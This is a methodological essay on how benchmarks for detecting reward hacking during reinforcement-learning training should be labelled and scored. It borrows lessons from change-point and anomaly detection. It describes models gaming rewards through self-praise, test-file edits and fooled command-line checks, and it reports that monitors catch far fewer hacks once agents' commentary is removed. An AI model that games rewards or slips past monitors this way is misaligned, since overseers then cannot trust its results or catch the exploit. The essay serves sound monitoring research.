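Van den Burg and Williams scored each method in two ways, both of which keep the five annotators' marks separate to some extent instead of merging them into one reference. For the F1 score, a detection is correct if it falls within five steps of a change that any annotator marked, and recall is the average over the five annotators. The covering score measures how well the segments between detected changes overlap with each annotator's segments. When they scored each annotator against the other four, the median was about 0.9 on F1 and 0.8 on covering.

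The choice of score affected the ranking of the methods. With default settings on series of a single variable, a baseline that never reports a change had an F1 of 0.645, while BOCPDMS, a Bayesian method, had 0.495. On the covering score, BOCPDMS was slightly higher, with 0.590 against 0.566. No method was significantly better than the never-change baseline at default settings. That finding was possible only because the benchmark included the baseline and some series with few or no changes.

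The five-step margin would be strict for CHERRL. RHDA-Plus and CC-Sonnet each fall within five steps of the reference onset in two of the six runs. A margin that small makes sense for the HealthBench lexical run, where all the candidate onsets lie within four steps of each other, but not for the format run.

With several annotators, researchers also have to decide how many must agree. In *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026), five people marked changes in measurements of software speed. At least one person marked each of about 5,800 points as a change. At least two people marked 3,286 of them, at least three marked 1,938, and all five marked only 618. A detector that flagged exactly these 5,800 points would have perfect precision if one person's mark were enough, but about 11% if all five had to agree.

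Some of this disagreement arises because people differ in how sensitive they are to small changes. In *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026), eleven Mozilla annotators marked 174 series. Some averaged one or two changes per series and others up to 14. Their average F1 against one another was 0.76 with a five-point margin, and they agreed less on the series they rated difficult. The paper concludes that the labels are good enough for testing detectors because people reliably agree on the clear changes. That is reasonable when the clear changes are what matters, but a benchmark for early detection depends on the unclear ones. If it kept only unanimous onsets, it would probably lose gradual runs like the format run.

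### Hindsight and the reward curve

A person who labels a finished run usually knows how it ended. Medical researchers face the same problem when they review old cases for missed diagnoses. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that reviewers who know the outcome overestimate how likely the correct diagnosis was at the time.

Vandendaele, Jidkova and colleagues (2022), in *In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms*, show how labels can change as a reviewer learns more. They gave an experienced radiologist mammograms that the original readers had judged negative, from 210 women whose cancer was found at a later screening. Comparing them with the later mammograms, the radiologist classified 25 (11.9%) as showing a clearly visible tumour. After learning each tumour's position, size and type, the radiologist reviewed the same images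 and raised the count to 39 (18.6%).

The additional 14 may be correct. Knowing where to look can help a radiologist see a tumour that really is there. Because the study had only one reviewer, it can't separate better detection from bias. But Vandendaele and colleagues argue that the 19% can't all count as screening mistakes, partly because the original readers didn't have this information.

The same distinction applies to reward hacking. Hindsight is useful for identifying when the model began to use an exploit, because someone who knows the final form of the hack can recognise an early version. But it sets too high a standard for when a monitor should have raised the alarm. A single sentence of self-praise at step 200 looks like the start of the hack to a person who has read step 600, but a monitor at step 200 may be unable to distinguish it from any other friendly closing. CHERRL's text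 patterns have this hindsight built in, because Wang and colleagues based them on the injected bias, which the detectors had to discover.

If a labeller can see on the reward curve that the proxy and gold rewards separate at step 300, they may look for the first hack near that step and read ambiguous answers there as hacks. Their label would then seem to confirm the curve despite being partly based on it, and a detector that uses the curve would get undeserved credit for agreeing with a human.

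Clinical trials offer some evidence on how large such effects can be, because in some trials the people who assess patients know which treatment each one received. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reviews studies that compared these trials with blinded ones. When the outcome was the time until some event and assessors had to use their judgement, hazard ratios were on average 27% lower without blinding, which made the treatments look better than they were. That estimate comes from a single study, and its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 7% to 43%. There was almost no effect when objective and subjective outcomes were combined. Knowing the treatment seems to matter mainly when assessors have to use judgement, and deciding when a habit of flattery became a hack takes a lot of judgement.

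No comparable measurement exists for reward-hacking labels in these benchmarks, so the medical figures show only that the risk is real. CHERRL's audit did well to hide the step and the reward from the annotators. But the annotators had also written the paper, and they had a definition of the shortcut in front of them. Someone reading the same answers without that definition might not have noticed the self-praise until it was much more common.

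## Checking for the flaws found in anomaly detection benchmarks

A benchmark with careful labels can still be so easy that it fails to separate good detectors from bad ones. Researchers who look for anomalies in time series, such as server loads or heartbeats, had reported rising scores on a few public datasets for years. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) audited these datasets, which came from Yahoo, NASA, the software company Numenta and a research group that had recorded server machines. Most of the series had at least one of four flaws: trivial anomalies, too many anomalies, wrong labels, or anomalies bunched near the end. Each flaw suggests a check on a reward-hacking benchmark, and most of the checks need only the logs researchers already have.

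### One-line baselines

Wu and Keogh call a problem trivial if one line of MATLAB code solves it using only basic operations, such as a mean, a maximum or the difference between neighbouring points. Their line for the Yahoo data flags a point when the change from the previous point exceeds a limit. The limit can be a constant or depend on the average and spread of nearby changes. They searched by brute force for constants that worked on each series and solved 316 of 367 (86.1%). A single constant was enough for 193 of them.

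They don't claim that such a line is a good detector. They write that if one line of code could tell two species of mosquito apart in photographs, we would suspect a trick, such as one species' photographs being saved as JPEGs and the other's as GIFs. A complicated classifier might still have learned something about mosquitoes, but its score on those photographs would be poor evidence that it had.

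These baselines play the same role for reward hacking:

| Baseline | Score or signal | What its success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Output length | Number of tokens | Hacks are padded or cut short |
| Phrase count | Uses of one word or phrase | The exploit or prompt leaves stock wording |
| Test-file flag | Whether the test file changed | All hacks take one route |
| Reward jump | Rise in average reward | The reward curve gives the onset away |
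| Step number | The training step | Hacks simply come later |

To test rollout labels, researchers can treat each value as a suspicion score and compute its AUROC. The test-file flag in *hacktrace*, for example, scored 0.920 without reading any code. The step number is a baseline that is easy to overlook. Suppose the invented run from earlier, where the hack rate follows a logistic curve centred on step 200, lasts 400 steps with the same number of rollouts at each. Ranking rollouts by step number alone gives an AUROC of 0.97, because most hacks come late and most honest rollouts come early. Anything that drifts steadily during training, such as answer length, can score above 0.5 for the same reason. Comparing hacks only with honest rollouts from the same few steps lowers the step-number baseline to about 0.5.

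A simple rule for predicting the labeled onset is to choose the step where reward jumps the most, measured as the average over the next ten steps minus the average over the previous ten. If reward rises in line with the hack rate, this rule gives about step 200 in the invented run. That is almost exactly right if the onset is the 50% crossing, but 73 steps late if it is the 5% crossing. Changing the definition of onset can therefore turn a trivial benchmark into a harder one, even with the same logs.

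Wu and Keogh's method needs one change here. In a Numenta forum thread named after their paper, *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, one reader objected that a fair test would run the same line of code on all 58 of Numenta's series instead of fitting it to one at a time. The objection also partly applies to the Yahoo result, because the constants varied from series to series. Wu and Keogh accept that someone would have to learn such constants from training data. But a Yahoo series has well over a thousand ordinary points, so a constant that separates them all from the anomalies is still informative.

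A training run has only one onset, and any feature that rises throughout the run will cross some threshold exactly at that onset. Fitting the threshold to each run would therefore make nearly every benchmark look trivial. Researchers should choose the threshold using other runs and apply it unchanged.

Researchers should also report how many rules they tried, because reporting only the best of dozens of phrases can make a benchmark look easier than it is, just as trying dozens of settings can make a detector look better. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) scored detectors with no skill, such as random numbers, on 250 series and counted how often they came within 10% of the best of six real detectors. On AUROC, one random attempt came that close on 4% of series, and the best of 41 attempts did on 60%. On the area under the precision-recall curve, which stays low for random scores when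 anomalies are rare, the figures were 2% and 8%.

The right way to handle a trivial dataset is less clear. Liu and Paparrizos (2024) argue in *The Elephant in the Room* that triviality alone may not justify discarding a dataset, because sophisticated methods sometimes fail on easy cases too. Many real hacks are also blatant, and a good detector should catch them. Researchers can reasonably keep the easy cases if they report the baseline's score beside the detector's, so that readers can see how much the detector adds.

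### Removing an obvious cue

When a baseline succeeds, researchers can remove the cue it uses and score the detector again. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues did this in *Terminal Wrench* (2026) with the text agents write about their own work. Their dataset contains 331 command-line tasks whose automatic checks an agent can fool. They prompted three frontier models to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended, and confirmed 3,632 hacks. For comparison, they used 2,352 successful attempts from agents without that prompt.

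GPT-5.4 then rated how suspicious each transcript looked. It rated the hacks in three versions: the complete transcript, one with the reasoning reworded to remove any open mention of hacking, and one with only the commands and their results.

| Version of the hacks | AUROC | Hacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning reworded | 0.95 | 62% |
| Commentary removed | 0.92 | 44% |

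With the commentary removed, the monitor caught about half as many hacks at a threshold someone might use, even though AUROC fell by only five points. The drop in AUROC also varied by model. Without the commentary, AUROC was 0.88 for hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.95 for those by GPT-5.4.

However, the comparison evidently removed commentary only from the hacks, since the honest transcripts have exactly the same average suspicion score in all three rows. Without commentary, GPT-5.4 might have given the honest transcripts higher suspicion scores, which would make the true drop larger, or lower scores, which would make it smaller. A better test would remove the commentary from both groups.

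The groups also differ in their prompts. Agents in the dataset that received the hacking prompt still solved the task legitimately 1,216 times, and researchers could control for the prompt by using those attempts as the honest group. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,027 of them, so this would work much better for Claude than for the other two models.

### Too many hacks

In three of NASA's datasets, a single continuous stretch marked as anomalous makes up more than half of the test data, and in about a dozen others such a stretch makes up at least a third. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to ten datasets that record several measurements at once. In one of them, 72% of the test data is anomalous.

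Hacks outnumber honest attempts in Terminal Wrench's monitoring test as well, at 61% of the transcripts. That is fine for studying exploits, but precision on such a mix is far above what it would be in early training. Suppose that a detector has 90% recall and a 2.2% false-positive rate. These are its results on 10,000 rollouts:

| Hacks in the data | Hacks caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
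| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 110 | 98% |
| 90 (0.9%) | 81 | 218 | 27% |
| 9 (0.09%) | 8 | 220 | 4% |

The lower rates are realistic: they match Qwen3-8B's under the neutral prompt in *hacktrace* with read-only tests and Qwen3-4B's before training on LeetCode problems.

The check needs no new data. With recall R, false-positive rate F and a share p of hacks, precision is

pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

Researchers can report precision for several values of p, the share of transcripts that are hacks, alongside the precision on their own test set. At a 5% false-positive rate, the monitor in Terminal Wrench has 96% precision on the dataset's own mix of transcripts, but it would have 13% if hacks were 0.9% of transcripts. With the commentary removed, its precision at that 0.9% share would be 7%.

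The detector in the table would need a false-positive rate of 0.02% to have 98% precision when 0.9% of rollouts are hacks. By a standard rule of thumb, seeing no false flags in n honest rollouts supports a rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.02% would therefore take about 15,000 honest rollouts with no false flags. Flagging none of Terminal Wrench's 2,352 honest attempts would only support a rate below 0.13%.

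The formula also assumes that the detector catches rare early hacks as reliably as common late ones. Recall might well be lower early on, when the model is still exploring, so researchers should measure it separately on rollouts from before the onset.

A benchmark can also contain many hacks with little variety. In the SWaT water-treatment dataset, Correia and colleagues found that a fixed threshold on one sensor gives a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.63. One long anomaly makes up about 65% of the anomalous data, and catching it is nearly enough to reach that recall. Similarly, a training run that settles on one exploit produces thousands of nearly identical hacks, so a benchmark should also report how many distinct exploits a detector caught.

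### Rereading the false alarms

Dozens of papers have compared methods on Numenta's record of New York taxi demand, which has five labelled anomalies: the city marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that equally deserved a label, including Independence Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict officers over the death of Eric Garner. They also attribute the marathon anomaly to the clocks changing on the same day. A detector that found only the unlabelled events would have scored zero, despite finding real disruptions to the city's traffic.

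Wu and Keogh acknowledge that the people who label a dataset may have information that isn't in the published data. But some errors are hard to explain that way, such as the different labels on two nearly identical dropouts in one Yahoo series.

Researchers can look for a hacking benchmark's missing labels among the detector's false alarms. *TimeInf* (2024), which introduces a way of scoring how unusual each part of a time series is, gives examples of unlabelled segments that scored highly and looked clearly anomalous. Most of the false alarms from Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor may likewise be hacks that were never labelled.

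Suppose the labels in the 0.9% row of the table had missed 60 hacks and the detector had caught 54 of them. Then 54 of the 218 flags counted as false would be correct, and the detector's precision would be 45% instead of 27%. Researchers could discover this by rereading those 218 rollouts.

Rereading only the flagged rollouts favors the detector, however, because corrections can only raise its score, and the hacks that both the labels and the detector missed stay hidden. After the corrections in this example, recall appears to be 135 of 144, or 94%, when it is really 135 of 150, or 90%. A random sample of the unflagged rollouts would probably miss these hacks, because there are only six among about 9,700 rollouts. Rereading what other detectors flagged is more promising. The reader shouldn't know which detector flagged a rollout, and the set should include some ordinary honest rollouts and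 some known hacks.

If rereading turns up hacks from before the reference onset, researchers should apply the onset definition again and rescore every detector.

Labels can also be consistently early or late. In *TimeSeriesBench*, Si, Li and colleagues (2024) test whether detectors respond within a set number of points, but warn that this test is valid only if the labels have no such bias. CHERRL's reference onsets are at or near the start of their intervals, so they would be a poor fit for it.

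### Guessing from position

Many of the anomalies in Yahoo's real data come near the end of the series, perhaps because the recording stopped when something broke. Wu and Keogh point out that an algorithm that always flags the last point would have an excellent chance of being right. The same Numenta forum reader doubted that this would work on Numenta's data, where a detection has to fall inside a labelled window. Correia and colleagues note more generally that systems usually work normally before they fail, so anomalies may naturally come late.

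Hacking also tends to follow a period of honest work, and researchers decide when the run stops. If they stop it once hacking has taken over, the onset will fall at a similar fraction of every run. The simulator behind EvalStop is programmed so that every hacking job peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through. Without using any scores, a detector that always predicted 65% would never be off by more than 10% of the run, apart from rounding.

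Researchers can run the check by leaving out one run, finding the fraction that gives the smallest typical error on the others, and using it to predict the onset in the run left out. They then repeat this for every run and compare the total error with the detector's. They should do the same with a fixed step, which did badly on CHERRL, because a fixed step and a fixed fraction can give different results when runs differ in length.

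If the fixed-fraction rule does well, cutting the logs at random points after the onset will weaken it. An onset at step 100 is 80% of the way through a log cut at step 125 but 25% of the way through one cut at step 400. Cutting the logs doesn't change the step at which the onset occurs, so weakening the fixed-step rule would require runs with onsets at different steps.

### What followed the audit

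Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning the four collections and published a replacement, the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive. They had written to hundreds of research groups asking for data and received none. Each of the archive's 250 series contains one labelled anomaly, so a detector only has to locate the anomaly, and its score is the share of series in which it locates it correctly.

They used two methods to make sure the labels were correct. For some natural anomalies, they checked a second recording that detectors don't receive. In one series, for example, the anomaly is a subtle change in a pulse signal, and a heart recording made at the same time shows an abnormal beat at that point. They also planted anomalies that could plausibly have occurred. One series records a person's right foot while walking, with a single step replaced by a step from the weaker left foot. Nine out of ten volunteers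 found it after careful inspection. They kept a few series in which one line of code might find the anomaly, because real anomalies are sometimes that obvious.

The archive has drawn criticism of its own. Rewicki, Denzler and Niebling (2022), in *Is it worth it?*, note that most of its anomalies are artificial. Liu and Paparrizos object that one anomaly per series is unrealistic and that other suspicious regions went unlabelled. Correia and colleagues can't recommend it for complex industrial systems because every series has only one variable. The first two objections also apply to researchers who plant exploits to get clean labels.

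Liu and Paparrizos built a larger benchmark, TSB-AD, with 1,070 series from 40 datasets. Four annotators removed series with common flaws and used detection algorithms to help check the labels. They kept 228 of the 250 UCR series, 28 of Numenta's 58 and 259 of Yahoo's 367. Wu and Keogh had solved 316 of the Yahoo series with one line of code, and the annotators removed only 108, so at least 208 of the solved series remain. Only 32 Yahoo series are in the main evaluation set, which limits their influence.

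Using detectors to check labels can bias a benchmark toward anomalies that existing methods already catch. Liu and Paparrizos treated a label as confirmed if at least one detector could match it exactly. They examined the remaining cases further and tried to keep anomalies that were merely hard to find, but a procedure like this can still favor the easier ones. A hacking benchmark that kept only the hacks its monitors agreed on would have the same bias.

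Researchers still disagree over which datasets to keep. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) leaves out the Yahoo and Numenta parts of TSB-AD, along with two others, because they still have quality problems. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) traced all 128 datasets in UCR's older time series classification archive to their sources. It found that many of the tasks were artificial and calls for evaluations closer to real problems.

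The doubts raised in the audit about complicated methods have held up fairly well. On the UCR anomaly archive, Rewicki and colleagues found that three classical methods generally beat three deep-learning ones. More than half of the top 12 methods on TSB-AD's single-variable series were statistical. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) reports that a linear model consistently outperforms leading deep detectors on widely used benchmarks.

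But neural networks have also made progress on the newer data. *PaAno* (Park and Kang, 2026) used a small network to beat both the older methods and much larger networks on TSB-AD. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* reports a new neural method that scored 45.7 out of 100 on a precision-recall measure on the UCR archive. The best classical method scored 39.0, and many other deep networks scored less than 10. Scores this far below 100 leave plenty of room to tell detectors apart.

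### Where hacking differs from an anomaly

An anomaly in a time series is usually brief, whereas a model that has learned a hack that earns high reward tends to keep using it. A test set in which half the rollouts are hacks may therefore accurately represent late training, even though the same share of anomalies would be a flaw in most anomaly data. The density check matters mainly for claims about the period before and around onset, when hacks are still rare.

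Training also changes the model throughout the run. Each UCR series begins with a stretch of normal data that a detector can learn from, and anything unlike it is suspicious. Early rollouts can't serve as a fixed picture of normal behavior because honest improvement also changes a model's answers, a problem that also limits Miao and colleagues' outlier measure. Wu and Keogh made sure that harmless variation, such as a change of walking speed at the end of the track, appeared in both the training and test parts of their gait series. Clean runs would similarly give a hacking detector examples of the harmless changes that occur during training.

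The biggest practical difference is the number of cases. Wu and Keogh found that one line of code solved 86% of 367 Yahoo series, and the sampling uncertainty for that figure is only about four percentage points either way. CHERRL has six scored runs. If a one-line rule found the onset in five of them, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 36% to nearly 100%. Sample size is less of a problem for the rollout-level checks, although rollouts from one run resemble one another and so provide less information than the same number from separate runs.

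## Choosing how to score alarms

Even when a benchmark has careful labels and no one-line solution, its ranking of detectors depends on the rule that turns alarms into scores. The rule determines whether an alarm ten steps before the onset scores higher than one thirty steps after it, and what score a detector gets for raising no alarm.

### What the usual rules reward

The simplest rule scores an alarm by its distance in steps from the reference onset, treating early and late alarms alike. This suits searches through a finished log, where either error leads an investigator to the wrong checkpoint. Distance to an interval, which CHERRL also reports, is more lenient when the reference is uncertain.

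With a tolerance window, an alarm is correct if it falls within a set number of steps of the onset. This prevents one alarm far from the onset from dominating the total, but with a ten-step window, an alarm 11 steps late gets the same score as one 300 steps late.

Another option is to label every step as clean or hacking and compute precision and recall over steps. This mostly rewards a detector for continuing to flag hacking long after onset. Suppose a run has 300 clean steps followed by 300 hacking steps, and a detector starts flagging 30 steps late and never stops. Its recall is 90%. If the hacking continues for another 600 steps, recall rises to 97%, though the alarm was just as late. A detector that flagged only the exact onset step would have a recall of 0.3% in the shorter run.

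### Point adjustment

Researchers in anomaly detection dealt with that last problem by adjusting the predictions before scoring them. Under point adjustment, if a detector flags any step in a continuous anomalous stretch, every step in the stretch counts as found. This is sensible because, as Si and colleagues argue, a system's operators need only one alert per incident. But each false flag still counts as only one wrong step, whereas a single lucky flag can count as hundreds of correct ones.

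In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022), Kim, Choi and colleagues gave every time step a random anomaly score, chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, and compared that F1 with those of seven published methods. They used datasets from two water-system testbeds (SWaT and WADI), NASA spacecraft (MSL and SMAP) and server machines (SMD).

| Dataset | Random, adjusted | Best method, adjusted | Random, unadjusted | Best method, unadjusted |
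|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 |
| WADI | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 |
| MSL | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| SMAP | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 |
| SMD | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven methods on four of the five datasets. SMD was the exception, probably because its anomalies average 90 steps, compared with hundreds or thousands in the other datasets. A random flag is less likely to land in a shorter anomaly.

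Removing the adjustment reveals that random scores perform poorly, but it doesn't show that the published methods are good. On SWaT, an untrained neural network with random weights had an unadjusted F1 of 0.789, higher than five of the seven methods.

Reward hacking is close to the worst case for point adjustment, because the anomalous stretch usually lasts for the rest of the run. Take the 600-step run again, with a detector that fires at random on 1% of steps. The chance that it fires at least once during the 300 hacking steps is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. It also produces about three false flags in the clean half. These are its scores under several rules, calculated from expected counts:

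| Rule | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step counts separately | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Point adjustment | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Point adjustment, if the first flag comes within ten steps | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Recall by stretch, precision by step | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| The whole stretch counts as one event | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The last three rows are proposed fixes. Si and colleagues describe the ten-step version as a limit on latency. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a taxonomy of these measures, recommends the composite F-score (fourth row) when one warning during an anomaly is enough. This score still gives the random detector 0.66, because half the steps in this run are hacking, so random flags are right half the time. Counting the hacking stretch as one event lowers the detector's score to 0.38, because three false alarms now count against one detection.

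Kim and colleagues suggest applying the adjustment only when a detector has flagged more than K% of a stretch. That would keep the random detector from scoring well for almost any K, but it would also penalise a good alarm that sounds only once, at the onset.

Some newer measures also have weaknesses. Affiliation-F1 gives credit for flags that are near an anomaly in time, and Lyu found that a single set of random scores typically gets 0.68 on it. The best of three random attempts came within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of the series. Park and Kang dropped point adjustment and added measures that need no threshold. Those measures are reasonable for comparing anomaly scores, but someone watching a training run still has to decide when to stop it.

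### Delay and false alarms

If a developer stops training at the first alarm, only the first alarm matters. The random detector has a 95% chance of firing during the clean half of the run, so it would nearly always stop training before any hacking had begun.

Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1950s as sequential change detection. They judge a method by two numbers: the average delay between a change and the alarm, and the average time to a false alarm when no change happens. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains why the second number is a time instead of a probability. If the date of the change is fixed but unknown, the probability of a false alarm before it is not well defined. For the random detector, both numbers are about 100 steps, which shows that it doesn't respond to hacking.

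A detection delay is meaningful only alongside the false-alarm rate, because lowering the threshold shortens the delay but brings more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with noisy data whose average shifts slightly at step 500. With a threshold of 2, the method detects the shift 60 steps late. With a threshold of 1, it would react faster to a change, but it gives a false alarm at step 112.

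The method in that example is Page's cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the evidence for a change:

W(n) = max(0, W(n − 1) + ℓ(n))

Here ℓ(n) is the logarithm of how much more likely the data at step n are after the change than before it. Ordinary data push W down towards zero, and data typical of the changed state push it up. The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold.

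A monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate produces about 12 flags in a clean step of 250 rollouts and about 22 in a step with a 5% hack rate. If CUSUM is tuned to detect that hack rate, a step with 12 flags lowers the total by 2.9 and a step with 22 raises it by 3.1. A threshold of 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, keeps the average time to a false alarm to at least 1,000 steps. Three steps in a row with 22 flags would trigger the alarm.

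No method can do much better. Xie and colleagues give a lower limit on the delay. It is approximately the logarithm of the required time to a false alarm, divided by the average evidence per step after the change. For a jump from no hacking to a 5% hack rate, the limit is between two and three steps. For a jump to 1%, it is about 49 steps, because the same monitor then produces barely two extra flags per step. Researchers who set a benchmark's onset at 1% should expect long delays even from an excellent detector.

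These limits assume that the change is abrupt and the data are independent, but usually neither is true of a training run. In the logistic run used earlier, the hack rate takes 41 steps to climb from 1% to 5%, so most of the evidence would come from the later part of the rise.

The theory also has no single definition of the shortest delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, notes that at a fixed false-alarm level, no method has the smallest delay for every possible date of the change. Researchers therefore minimise the worst-case delay. Lorden's version assumes the worst possible date and the worst possible data before it. A milder version by Moshe Pollak assumes the worst date but averages over the earlier data.

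*A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) says that Lorden's measure fits changes that depend on the observations, while Pollak's fits changes with an independent cause. Reward hacking seems closer to Lorden's case, because a hack that happens to appear in an early batch and earns reward makes later hacks more likely. A benchmark with a few runs can't estimate the true worst case but can report the longest delay alongside the average.

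### Early alarms

In change-detection theory, any alarm before the change is false. But if the reference onset is a 50% hack rate, an alarm when the rate is 20% comes before the onset and is still correct, because the model is already hacking. Crediting the detector with lead time requires evidence that it responded to a real change.

One compromise is to give early and late errors different weights. Deng and colleagues do this when they predict the 20th percentile of the onset, a deliberately cautious estimate of how long a training recipe can run before hacking takes over. They penalize a prediction 20 steps too late four times as heavily as one 20 steps too early.

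The same four-to-one weights would change how the detectors rank in CHERRL. The table adds up each detector's late and early errors over the six runs, using the signed errors that Wang and colleagues published.

| Detector | Steps late | Steps early | Equal weights | Late errors × 4 | Early errors × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA-Plus | 109 | 11 | 120 | 447 | 153 |
| RHDA-397B | 151 | 16 | 167 | 620 | 215 |
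| CC-Qwen | 198 | 0 | 198 | 792 | 198 |
| CC-Sonnet | 240 | 29 | 269 | 989 | 356 |
| CC-Opus | 76 | 198 | 274 | 502 | 868 |
| CC-Haiku | 118 | 302 | 420 | 774 | 1,326 |

RHDA-Plus ranks first whether early or late errors count more. CC-Opus ranks second if late errors count more and fifth if early errors do, while CC-Sonnet falls from fourth to last when late errors count more. Equal weights are defensible here because these detectors were dating hacks in finished logs. For live alarms, researchers should at least publish whether each error was early or late, so that readers can apply their own weights.

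### Misses

Leaving misses out of summed error favors detectors that miss runs, because a missed run adds nothing to the total. In CHERRL, the simple monitor without reward access missed three of the six runs. Its summed error over the other three is 217, which looks better than CC-Sonnet's 269 over all six. Wang and colleagues mark the monitor's total as partial and list its misses in a separate column, but sorting the table by total error would still put the monitor ahead of CC-Sonnet.

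Scoring a miss as the number of steps left in the run would avoid this, but the penalty would then depend on how long the researchers happened to keep training. It is better to cap every error at a fixed number of steps and score a miss at the cap. With a cap of 100, the monitor's total becomes 471 and CC-Sonnet's becomes 231. The cap is arbitrary, so researchers should choose it before seeing the results and still report the number of misses.

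The same problem can arise within a single run when researchers repeat a trial. Wang and colleagues average the onset over the repetitions that raised an alarm and record the others separately, so a detector that raises an alarm in one trial out of five can still have an onset that looks precise. Averages can also hide disagreement between the trials that did raise an alarm. On four of the runs, the simple monitor's onset estimates within a run had a typical spread of about 160 steps, so its average may be far from any onset it reported.

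### Runs that never hack

A run without hacking has no onset, so there is no distance between onset and alarm to measure. Such runs should count only towards the false-alarm rate, and the benchmark should report how many of them set off the detector. Giving them an artificial onset at the last step would count the correct absence of an alarm as a miss and a false alarm near the end as an accurate detection.

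Researchers also have to decide which runs are clean. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* counts whole runs, as a benchmark for alarms should. It classifies a model as hacking when exploits outnumber correct answers, or when the share of correct answers falls below half of the original model's. The paper treats the second case as a way of hacking the monitor. Under this definition, an alarm on such a run is correct even if nobody can find an exploit.

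A run whose hack rate peaks at 20% would count as "never hacked" under a 50% threshold, but calling an alarm on it false would be unfair. Only runs where hacking stayed near zero throughout should count as clean. Researchers can separately report runs that had more hacking than that but never reached the threshold.

### Wrong explanations

An alarm with the right timing and the wrong cause is enough to stop a run but not to fix the reward. RHDA-397B raised such an alarm on the HealthBench self-praise run, where only RHDA-Plus, CC-Sonnet and CC-Opus identified the self-praise. If credit required the right cause, RHDA-Plus would score best on that run, with an error of six steps.

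Combining an alarm's timing and explanation in one score requires deciding how many steps a correct explanation is worth. A simpler method is to score timing separately and report the share of alarms whose explanations correctly identify the exploit, as judged by someone who doesn't know which detector produced each one. Detectors that output only a number can then be scored on timing alone.

### A minimum report

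A benchmark for live alarms should report the delay at a fixed false-alarm rate. Researchers would set the threshold on one group of clean runs, for example so that 5% of them trigger an alarm, then apply it unchanged to new runs. Correia and colleagues complain that most anomaly detection papers ignore real-world conditions when choosing a threshold. Many papers use whichever threshold gives the best F1 on the test data, as Kim and colleagues note, but nobody monitoring a new run could choose a threshold that way.

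Researchers should report the false-alarm rate per run, or give the length of the runs with it. If a detector averages 1,000 steps to a false alarm, and false alarms are equally likely at every step, about a quarter of clean 300-step runs would have one. Confirming a low rate also takes many runs. At 95% confidence, zero alarms in ten clean runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, and showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 clean runs without an alarm.

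Researchers should report the delay together with the share of hacking runs in which the alarm came before the onset and the share in which it never came. Otherwise a detector could improve its average delay by firing early or staying silent on difficult runs. It would be adequate to report, for example, that at a threshold that produced alarms in 3 of 60 clean runs, the detector fired early in 2 of 20 hacking runs, did not fire within 100 steps after the onset in 3, and had a median delay of 12 steps in the other 15. Researchers should also list the results for each run, because a median can hide one very long delay.

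Uncertainty should be estimated from the variation between runs, because rollouts from the same run aren't independent. If the correlation between rollouts in a run is 0.1, then 6,000 rollouts from six runs carry about as much information about an average as 59 independent ones.

In CHERRL, RHDA-Plus was an average of 25 steps closer to the reference onset than CC-Sonnet across six runs. Treating those runs as a random sample gives a rough 95% interval from 14 steps worse to 64 steps better. Six runs are too few to establish that RHDA-Plus is the better detector, though it may well be.

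### The case for a single number

One score is easier to use than a table with five columns, because someone choosing a detector has to make a single decision. If a benchmark reports many measures without ranking them, every team can advertise the one on which its detector did best. Choosing a main score in advance prevents that. It also forces the benchmark's designers to state how they weigh a late alarm against a false one, which readers would otherwise decide privately and inconsistently.

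Such a score should at least give zero to a detector with no skill. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a standard correction, which subtracts the score expected from a random detector and divides by the most that any detector could gain over it:

adjusted score = (score − random score) / (maximum score − random score)

In the 600-step example, random flags get a point-adjusted F1 of 0.97, so a detector with 0.98 scores only 0.33 after correction for chance. This correction can't fix a measure that rewards the wrong thing, and the random score depends on how often the random detector raises a flag.

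Expected cost is a better single number for live alarms. Suppose one run in five involves reward hacking and each step of delay costs 1 unit. Detector A has an average delay of 10 steps and false alarms in 20% of clean runs, while detector B has an average delay of 40 steps and false alarms in 2%. If a false alarm costs 100 units, because someone has to halt an expensive run and read transcripts, A costs 18 units per run and B costs 9.6. If a false alarm costs only 20 units, A costs 5.2 and B costs 8.3.

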